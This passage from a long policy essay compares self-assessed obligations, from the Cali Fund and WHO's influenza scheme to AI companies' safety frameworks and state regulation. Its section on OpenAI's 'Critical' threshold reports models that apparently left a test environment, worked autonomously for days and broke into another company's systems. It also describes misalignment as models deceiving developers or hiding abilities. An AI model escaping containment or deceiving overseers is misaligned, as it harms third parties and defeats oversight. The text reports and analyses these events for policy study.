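Trade bodies are trying to obtain that number. The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for online advertising, has been developing a way for publishers to charge AI companies by use. Chan said in 2025 that Perplexity was open to taking part but hadn't yet done so. A publisher-run group called SPUR has drawn up a Content Telemetry Framework (telemetry is the automatic reporting of measurements). Digiday describes its aim as a transparent, usage-based licensing system that publishers control. But if the AI company's own software produces the reports, such a standard gives publishers clearer figures that still come from the company, like the certified monthly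 reports songwriters get from streaming services.

Publishers could estimate citations without the company's help by putting thousands of questions to the search engine and recording which sites it cites. That would expose a gross error, such as a newspaper appearing in 5% of the test answers but getting credit for 0.5% of citations. Smaller discrepancies would be weak evidence of an error, because the test questions might differ from what real users ask, and only the AI company has the real questions.

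## Benefit-sharing for genetic resources and virus samples

When a cosmetics firm downloads the DNA sequence of a rainforest plant from a public database, nobody notifies the country where the plant grows. Two international schemes ask companies to pay for shared biological resources like this one. The Cali Fund, opened in February 2025, asks each company to calculate its own contribution as a share of its profit or revenue. The World Health Organization (WHO) sets one yearly total for the companies that use its influenza laboratories and divides it among them. By October 2026 the Cali Fund had received $6,000, while the WHO scheme is supposed to bring in $28 million every year.

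### Who should pay the Cali Fund

The Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty with 196 parties, requires companies that collect plants, animals or microbes in another country to get that country's consent and compensate it. But laboratories now put much of the same genetic information in online databases, where anyone can use it without visiting the country. At a summit in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, governments agreed to create a fund for contributions from companies that profit from this "digital sequence information".

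The treaty secretariat's guide for companies, *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (2026), names seven sectors, including drugs, cosmetics, plant and animal breeding, and technical services that apply AI to genetic data. Only large companies in those sectors are supposed to pay. A company is large if its three-year averages meet two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in revenue and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases are exempt.

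The suggested payment is 1% of yearly profit or 0.1% of yearly revenue, whichever the company chooses. The two come to the same amount when profit is 10% of revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the choice looks like this:

| Profit as a share of revenue | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30m | $10m | $10m |
| 10% | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| 3% | $3m | $10m | $3m |
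| Loss | Nothing | $10m | Nothing |

A very profitable company can cap its payment at 0.1% of revenue, and a company that reports a loss can pay nothing. Film studios have shown that companies have wide latitude in how they define profit.

It is also unclear what the rate applies to. The guide refers simply to annual profit or revenue, while Carbon Brief's *'Cali Fund' aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (2025) describes the payment as a cut of what companies earn from using the genetic material. For a drug company with $50 billion in revenue, a fifth of it from products that relied on sequence data, the first reading gives $50 million and the second $10 million. The second reading would also require somebody to decide which products relied on sequence data, and governments haven't yet agreed on an official definition of digital sequence information.

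These gaps would matter more if payment were mandatory, but Carbon Brief reports that the agreement says only that companies "should" contribute. The company makes nearly all of the five decisions behind a self-assessed bill and, unlike a taxpayer, also decides whether to pay at all.

Checking the amounts would be fairly easy, because most big companies publish their revenue and anyone can calculate 0.1% of it. The secretariat issues a certificate to a company whose contribution meets the rate, confirming that the company isn't expected to contribute more that year. But the guide describes no audit of the figures behind a contribution, and its section on accountability is mostly about how recipients spend the money.

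### Six thousand dollars

When the Cali Fund opened, the UNDP MPTF Office, the part of the United Nations that holds the fund's money, announced that companies "are now expected to contribute" (*The Cali Fund launches in the margins of the resumed session*, 2025). Within a week, industry groups were calling the fund the wrong approach (Chase-Lubitz, *Industry groups say Cali Fund for biodiversity 'not the right approach'*, 2025). The British government had already tried to recruit some first payers. One of its officials invited the drug company AstraZeneca to a meeting for businesses interested in "leading others", and the company declined but said it was open to later discussions, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation*.

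The Cali Fund received its first contribution in November 2025, nine months after its launch. It was $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI to support conservation. The company's chief executive, Paul Oldham, called the payment an "ice-breaker". His research had helped governments decide which sectors should pay, and his company was too small to be expected to pay. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, was the first to pledge a contribution but hadn't paid anything by December 2025.

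UNDP MPTF Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) shows that the fund had one contributor that year, $7 of interest, a $10 administration fee and a closing balance of $997. By the next biodiversity summit, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, the total received had reached $6,000, according to *Your Records Trained the Algorithm. What Did You Get Back?* (2026), a post on a Harvard health law blog. The post doesn't name who paid the other $5,000.

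Supporters had hoped the fund would raise $1 billion a year. At 0.1% of revenue, that would require payments from companies with combined sales of $1 trillion. A company that only just met the revenue and profit tests would pay $50,000 at either rate. After 20 months, the fund held about an eighth of that amount.

Oldham told Carbon Brief that some companies aren't serious about paying and are trying to delay. He thinks others have real concerns, such as whether the playing field is level and what the money will buy. The first concern is the more serious. Suppose two rival cosmetics firms each have revenue of $10 billion, and one pays the fund $10 million. Both can still use the same databases. The firm that paid gets a certificate that it won't be asked for more, but nobody can make the other firm pay.

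The question of how the money would be spent was fair in 2025, because governments hadn't agreed on a formula for dividing it among countries, though they had agreed that at least half should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Companies have also complained about legal uncertainty and about owing money under several agreements at once. Siva Thambisetty, a law professor at the London School of Economics, answered that such complaints would be more credible if industry groups encouraged their large members to start paying.

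The deterrence formula for taxpayers does not apply to the Cali Fund, because a company that ignores the fund owes nothing and so has no reason even to hide its revenue.

Governments disagree about whether to change this. According to automatically generated transcripts cited in EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026), Egypt argued in Yerevan on behalf of the African countries that companies shouldn't decide alone whether to contribute, while Russia stressed that payment is voluntary. The fund began without a list of the companies that should pay, and Russia also suggested using products to identify possible contributors.

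The summit's closing press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), reports nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding but doesn't mention the Cali Fund. Governments plan to review the fund's effectiveness at their next summit, in Ecuador in 2028.

### Sharing the cost of the influenza network

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. WHO coordinates a network of laboratories that collects viruses from patients around the world and helps turn some of them into strains that manufacturers can use. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's member states settled the wider dispute in 2011 by adopting the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

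Under the Framework, makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests that use the network pay a yearly "partnership contribution". These contributions are meant to cover half of the network's running costs. WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the total as $28 million a year, which implies that the network cost about $56 million a year when the sum was set. The money pays for work such as strengthening countries' ability to respond to a pandemic, for the response itself, and for the staff who run the scheme.

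WHO identifies the payers by sending a yearly questionnaire to existing contributors, to companies and institutions that do research on influenza, and to everyone its database lists as having received pandemic influenza material from the network. The database works like an employer's wage report, but it records only who received a sample, not how much they earned from it.

WHO sets each company's amount according to what it calls principles of transparency and equity, allowing for the company's nature and capacities. WHO's summary of the scheme describes the $28 million as money that manufacturers give each year, but it doesn't break down receipts by year or company. It mentions no disputes over shares, though a summary would be an unlikely place to report them. Even if WHO collected only half the money one year, that $14 million would be more than 2,000 times what the Cali Fund had received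 by October 2026.

A manufacturer that wants pandemic influenza samples from the network must also sign a contract with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced or reserving at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Each contract specifies who owes what. These promises have not been tested in an emergency, because the last influenza pandemic, in 2009, came before them. In the next one, governments may well press manufacturers to supply their own citizens first, whatever the contracts require.

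### What a fixed total does to cheating

Suppose four companies make all the world's influenza products, WHO divides its $28 million charge among them in proportion to their sales, and company A reports only half of what it sold.

| Company | True sales | Honest share | Share if A reports $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.0bn | $14.0m | $9.3m |
| B | $1.0bn | $7.0m | $9.3m |
| C | $0.5bn | $3.5m | $4.7m |
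| D | $0.5bn | $3.5m | $4.7m |
| Total | $4.0bn | $28.0m | $28.0m |

A saves $4.7 million, which its rivals have to pay. Company B's bill rises by a third, and B probably has a good idea of how much vaccine A sells. If WHO instead charged every company 0.7% of its sales, it would also raise $28 million if everyone were honest. But A could then save $7 million by reporting half its sales. WHO would lose that $7 million, and B would have no reason to care. So a fixed total makes underreporting less profitable and gives rivals, who are best placed to notice it, a reason to complain.

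It also avoids a problem that damaged the carbon market, where nearly everyone gained from errors in the same direction. If all four influenza companies halved their sales figures, each would still owe the same amount.

These advantages depend on companies being able to see one another's shares, and on the formula being tied to something they can't easily redefine. A fixed total also doesn't stop a company from accepting its share and then not paying, which would leave WHO to do without the money or persuade the others to cover it. But if A left its $14 million unpaid, half of the total would be missing, and the shortfall would be visible without an audit. The Cali Fund also publishes its receipts, but it has no list of what each company ought to pay, so its accounts can't show who hasn't paid.

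The drawback is that the total doesn't grow with the companies' gains. If sales of influenza products tripled, WHO would still receive $28 million, whereas a percentage of revenue would triple. Townsend's fixed payment has the same weakness. This weakness would be serious in AI companies' promises to share their gains, which are attractive mainly because the gains might be enormous. The influenza Framework partly avoids the problem through the vaccine contracts, since a promise of 10% of production grows with production.

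### Other reasons the results differ

The fixed total probably isn't the main reason WHO has done so much better. The schemes differ in several other ways, and we can't tell from two cases how much each difference matters.

- The Framework has had 15 years to settle down, and the Cali Fund less than two. But the Cali Fund's first 20 months don't look like the beginning of a slow climb towards $1 billion.
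- Influenza products come from a fairly small group of companies that deal with WHO regularly. The Cali Fund is asking companies in seven sectors, many of which may never have had anything to do with the biodiversity treaty.
- The influenza money helps to maintain a service that the payers use. A company that pays the Cali Fund is paying for conservation, which benefits its rivals just as much.
- WHO is asking a whole industry for $28 million. A single company with revenue of $28 billion would owe the Cali Fund that much at 0.1%.

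The need for samples probably matters most. A manufacturer that wants a pandemic virus from the network has to sign an agreement to get it, whereas a company that wants a DNA sequence can download it. If the Cali Fund set a total of $1 billion and divided it among companies by formula, they could ignore their shares as easily as they now ignore the rates. A fixed total helps stop companies from underpaying, but something else has to bring them into the scheme.

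Charging for access to the data would give the Cali Fund some of WHO's leverage, but it could also slow the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the treaty secretariat's guide, open sequence data helped more than 100 institutions develop them quickly for Covid-19. The mechanism behind the fund is also explicitly meant to keep access open. Governments could instead pass national laws that require payment from companies selling in their markets. This would leave the databases open, though companies would still have to work out which of their products they owed payment for.

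### The pandemic agreement's missing annex

Governments are now having the same argument about other dangerous viruses. On 20 May 2025, WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for future pandemics. Under its planned system for pathogen access and benefit-sharing, countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences, and participating manufacturers would supply WHO with vaccines, tests and treatments in return. During a pandemic, manufacturers would aim to supply 20% of their production in real time, at least half of it donated. The agreement left the details to an annex, which governments haven't finished.

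Countries that supply viruses have been more careful than the producers of *The Walking Dead*, who signed contracts before anyone had defined the profits they would share. The Pandemic Agreement doesn't open for signature until governments adopt its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, so these countries haven't yet conceded anything under it.

On 22 May 2026, with the annex still unfinished, WHO member states extended the talks by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two main disputes, one of which is how much of the contract to fix in advance. More than 80 countries, mainly African states and their allies, submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. Alternatively, the annex could set only binding minimum requirements, and WHO would negotiate the rest with each manufacturer. Individual contracts could better suit very different companies,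 but a manufacturer that WHO badly needed could hold out for easier terms, and companies' commitments would be harder to compare.

The other dispute is about genetic sequences. The African countries and the European Union have each proposed a model, and both include a network of laboratories, recognised databases and legally binding contracts. The models differ on where samples and data should be held, on what conditions they can be passed on, and when a company starts to owe something. The last point could decide whether the system collects anything, because a company could design a vaccine from a virus sequence in an open database without ever requesting a sample. If the duty to share begins only when a company receives a physical sample, that company would owe nothing, and the annex would have the same weakness as the Cali Fund. If the duty begins when a company uses the sequence, someone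 has to be able to prove that use.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the draft text negotiators took up in September 2026 noted a possible exclusion of influenza viruses from the new system. Presumably, the 2011 Framework would then continue to govern them and manufacturers would not have to pay under two schemes for the same virus.

The September meeting ended without consensus, although delegates said their positions were converging and saw no reason to rush. At the close of another round, held from 2 to 13 November, governments repeated their aim of having the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They could have called a special session before the end of 2026 if they had agreed sooner, but Buder reported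 in July that negotiators already thought this unlikely.

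## AI companies' safety frameworks

Countries that send flu viruses to WHO have a written agreement about what they should get back. The public has no such agreement with the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, and for several years it had only the safety rules those companies wrote for themselves. In a safety framework, an AI company names dangerous abilities its models might develop, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it will apply to models that have them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have followed.

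A framework usually works like this:

1. The company defines capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.
2. It tests its own models.
3. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.
4. It applies the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough.
5. It can rewrite any of this later.

The company therefore makes every decision that goes into a self-assessed bill, although it owes precautions instead of money. The third step matters most because a company that finds its model has crossed a threshold has to pay for safeguards and perhaps delay a launch, while a company that finds otherwise has to do neither. Fear of a disaster and of public embarrassment gives the company a reason, possibly a strong one, to acknowledge that a threshold has been crossed, but nobody outside the company sees most of the evidence.

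### Who decides and who may check

The three best-known frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The table uses the 2025 versions of the last two.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal councils |
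| When outsiders must review the decision | In narrow circumstances, or if the company's trust asks | The company chooses when to involve them | The company chooses when to involve them |
| What happens if rivals are less careful | It doesn't promise the strongest safeguards | It may lower its requirements | It treats its strongest measures as recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic and OpenAI each give a role to people outside management. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse management's decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust receive each risk assessment after the chief executive has approved it, but they have to approve it only if a major part of the argument for going ahead is that other companies' models pose the same risks. The trust helps choose the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

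Anthropic also shares its full assessments with at least 200 employees, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez saw a similar protection in large firms, where any one of many employees can expose tax evasion. This guards against lying more than against optimism, since employees who believe in the company's mission may overlook the same risks it does.

### "In conjunction with"

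The first public dispute over whether a company had broken its own framework was about how to interpret one condition. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for such models against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

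OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

| What the model can do | Safeguards needed, as the Midas Project reads the rule | Safeguards needed, as OpenAI reads it |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber ability and long-range autonomy | Yes | Yes |
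| High cyber ability only | Yes | No |

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to act against its developers. But the company conceded that its wording was ambiguous and clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Its customers and critics therefore learned how OpenAI read the rule at the same time as they learned that the model had passed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

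OpenAI's reading also makes the answer depend entirely on autonomy, which the company said it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on substitute tests, confirmed by the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. If that is right, the second row of the table may not describe GPT-5.3-Codex.

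The dispute resembles the one over Spotify Premium. In both, the party that owed chose a category based on a reading that was at least arguable, so the outcome depended on whether anyone had the power to contest it. Spotify's opponents had a statutory collective and a court, while the Midas Project could complain in public and hope that California's attorney general would act. His office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and there seems to have been no public ruling on the complaint since.

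### The "Critical" threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one unreleased, had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Critics immediately said that this must count as "Critical", the highest level of danger in OpenAI's safety framework.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*, describes the two ways a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI has promised that if a model reaches this level, it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

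Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading. He conceded that the best argument against his view is that the first route requires flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this case may not have included the most severe kind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this isn't Critical, OpenAI should explain how the threshold works.

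OpenAI didn't answer when Nolan asked whether the models had met the standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and said that the company was reviewing it with outside advisers, overseen by its board's safety committee, and would publish a technical report. That is a reasonable response to a break-in, but the promised halt depends on whether the models met the standard, and under the framework only OpenAI can answer that.

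The incident also weakened the position the company took in February. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, which looks like long-range autonomy by any definition. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

The response came from the state, not from the framework. In August California opened a formal investigation into the incident, and at the end of September it served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November it sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The court hasn't decided the case.

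### What Anthropic dropped

A company that promises to halt at a certain point has a reason never to find that it has reached that point. Anthropic cited this incentive as one of its reasons for abandoning such a promise. It described its earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

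Williams and Freund list the other main changes:

- Earlier versions specified safeguards for two levels of ability beyond current models, while the new one covers only the next level.
- Protection against theft of the model by a hostile state moved from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.
- Anthropic had promised a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher. It no longer promises one.

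The company kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. It added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that it calls non-binding. It also added a Risk Report, issued every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it hasn't released.

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite with three problems. First, its thresholds had turned out much vaguer than it expected. For example, models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, since specialists consider the highest security standard currently unachievable. It also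 argued that if a careful company pauses while careless ones go on, the careless ones set the pace.

Critics answered that people had relied on the old promise. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many had made important decisions because of it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. He gave his personal views in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post published the same day as version 3.0. He pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments, but admitted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to keep them.

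Karnofsky is right about the text. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore found the change less alarming than others did, and they already doubted that Anthropic would really pause. But the old and new rules differ when Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are. Under the old rule it kept the stronger safeguard until it had grounds to drop it, whereas now it goes without the safeguard until it has enough evidence to adopt it. Version 3.4 requires "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" that all competitors are safe. Rivals' security is mostly secret, so the evidence is likely to be unclear most of the time.

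One of Anthropic's new commitments resembles the most-favoured-nation clause under which Robert Kirkman's group received a second payment for *The Walking Dead*. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. Kirkman could sue over his clause, but Anthropic itself decides whether the safeguard is better, what it would cost and whether the effort was significant.

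Williams and Freund were favourable on balance, because they prefer an honest account of what a company will do to a promise it won't keep. They seem right that an openly weak promise does less harm than a false strong one, but the people the promise was meant to protect still have less protection than they thought.

### A threshold that keeps moving

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy in under three years, and in early December it still listed the July 2026 version as current. It publishes every change with an explanation, which is better than how Amazon handles its page counts. Even so, the history of one threshold shows how much a definition can matter.

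Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for models that automate AI research. Anthropic treats it as crossed if models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice the normal speed, plausibly because of automation. Twice the normal speed means two years of progress in one, so if the normal yearly gain is a factor of 9, the doubled gain is a factor of 9 × 9, or 81.

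Suppose that without AI tools, progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, perhaps because chips ran short, and that the tools bring it back to 9. By this measure the tools have doubled the speed, since a factor of 9 is two years of progress at a factor of 3. But the pace is no faster than before, and the July 2026 version clarifies that this doesn't count. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should catch an acceleration that feeds on itself, whereas a steady pace may continue as it is. That choice is defensible, but the company made it while its own models were getting close to the threshold.

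Some earlier revisions were more directly connected to Anthropic's own conduct. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year and reported a few failures to follow its rules to the letter. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that none of this had made its models much riskier. The new policy then lengthened the interval to six months, to avoid rushed testing. The three-day delay was trivial, and the longer interval may well have led to better tests, but Anthropic was able to extend a deadline it had missed, which few taxpayers can do.

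Anthropic also grades the goals in its Roadmap. In February 2026 it set a goal of developing an internal method for finding ways around its weapons filters that would match the combined results of everyone in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared its results with the programme's, declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early, and removed it from the list. Anthropic chose the goal, the test and who would grade the result, though nothing suggests that the grade was wrong.

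### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic's disclosures are evidence that self-reporting has some value. Its August 2026 Risk Report raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", a change a company is unlikely to make for advertising.

The same report disclosed a failure in the safeguards the company had promised to keep. According to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026), the filters were off from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging, so no reviewer would have seen a warning.

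Afterwards Anthropic had one of its models search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing, so the harm was probably small. But during those eleven months Anthropic published a Risk Report and rewrote its policy while a central safeguard had a gap that nobody had noticed. An outsider could not have found it by reading the public documents. The deterrence formula doesn't cover this kind of failure, because a company can't be deterred from something it doesn't know it is doing. Catching it requires someone to check whether the safeguard is running.

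### When Anthropic has to let reviewers in

Version 3.4 requires a full outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Both conditions must hold. A model counts as highly capable once it has crossed the threshold for automated research.

Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare that the redactions are too heavy. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. As of the August report the trust had not demanded a review, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, who thought it should at least do so next time.

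Anthropic's rules for choosing a reviewer are stricter than any in the carbon market. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal ties to its staff. The organisation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. After receiving the report, it has 30 days to comment publicly, and it can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. A separate yearly review by a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were correct.

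In practice, Anthropic has done more than the minimum it set for itself. Its February 2026 risk report claimed that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR publicly disagreed with a company that was cooperating with it, which is more than Gujarat's auditors usually did.

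Who funds the evaluator matters here too. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably keep operating without Anthropic's goodwill, whereas an auditor that lives on $480 fees from textile plants needs the goodwill of those plants.

The terms of access for outside reviewers have changed quickly. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, the company could veto publication or cut any passage. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic cut nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had seen only the internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would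 get access similar to that of employees and would publish its results.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on much more private data. Anthropic could now remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether the cuts mattered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Later that month the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary that gives little detail.

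### Scoring companies against their promises

Outsiders without such access can still compare what companies promised with what they have published. In July 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments to score the public record of 16 companies.

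OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17%. On that measure, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

These scores measure disclosure. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, though there are decent reasons not to describe a security system in detail. A company could also score well by describing excellent safeguards that it doesn't use. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't verify most of these promises, and weaker evidence that companies broke them.

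The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses expert judgement instead of a checklist. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five some form of D. No company got more than a D for existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of systems far more capable than today's. The institute campaigns against the race to build such systems, so its choice of indicators isn't neutral. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades, since the grades depend on how strict the experts were.

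### California's law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. The law covers the risk of catastrophic incidents, defined as those that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Johnston told Nolan that this is a low standard, because a company chooses its own plan, changes it as needed, and only has to avoid violating it or lying about it.

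The penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, whereas in the deterrence formula the fine grows with the amount hidden. Suppose a company gains $30 million by launching a month early without a safeguard it had promised. If the state is certain to catch it and counts one violation, the company still comes out $29 million ahead, and it would take 30 violations to wipe out the gain. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws may cost the company far more than the fine, so the law probably works mainly by giving officials a reason to investigate.

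*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence while nobody yet knows which rules would work. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their own practices but lets the government check their claims. The report accepts that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

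The Hugging Face break-in is an example of the second point. Senate Bill 53 didn't cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called that a mistake. An attack that kills nobody and costs less than $1 billion is well below the harm the law treats as catastrophic.

Safety promises may also escape legal enforcement when a company puts its legal obligations in a separate document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework for its obligations in California and Europe (OpenAI 2026). Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The companies may have separated the documents simply for clarity, but if only the compliance document is enforceable,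 each company decides which of its promises the state can enforce, and the pledge to halt at "Critical" might not be legally binding. No court seems to have ruled on this yet.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law that sets up independent organisations to verify AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state also set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and have the power to order a shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If adopted, these proposals would take the first of the five decisions away from the companies.

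### Europe, New York and Washington

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* describes laws in New York and Illinois that, like California's, cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

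The European Union can put more pressure on companies. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how. Companies that sign the code write a framework, as in California, but they must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million, so larger companies have more reason to comply. The European Commission gained the power to impose these fines only in August 2026.

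In the United States, ordinary consumer law may matter as much as AI law. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News). The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A voluntary safety promise is still a statement to customers, so a false one might be deceptive even if no AI law requires it. The danger is that companies respond by promising less. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework shows that a company can reduce its legal exposure without changing its safeguards.

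International agreements require less. The Next Web reported that in November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta didn't sign. The signers promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate," which they decide themselves. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

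### What an auditor would need

Most of these checks depend on frontier AI auditors, a profession that hardly exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers would know how thorough an audit had been. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, stays longer and takes less on trust.

- At level 1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time, with some access to non-public information.
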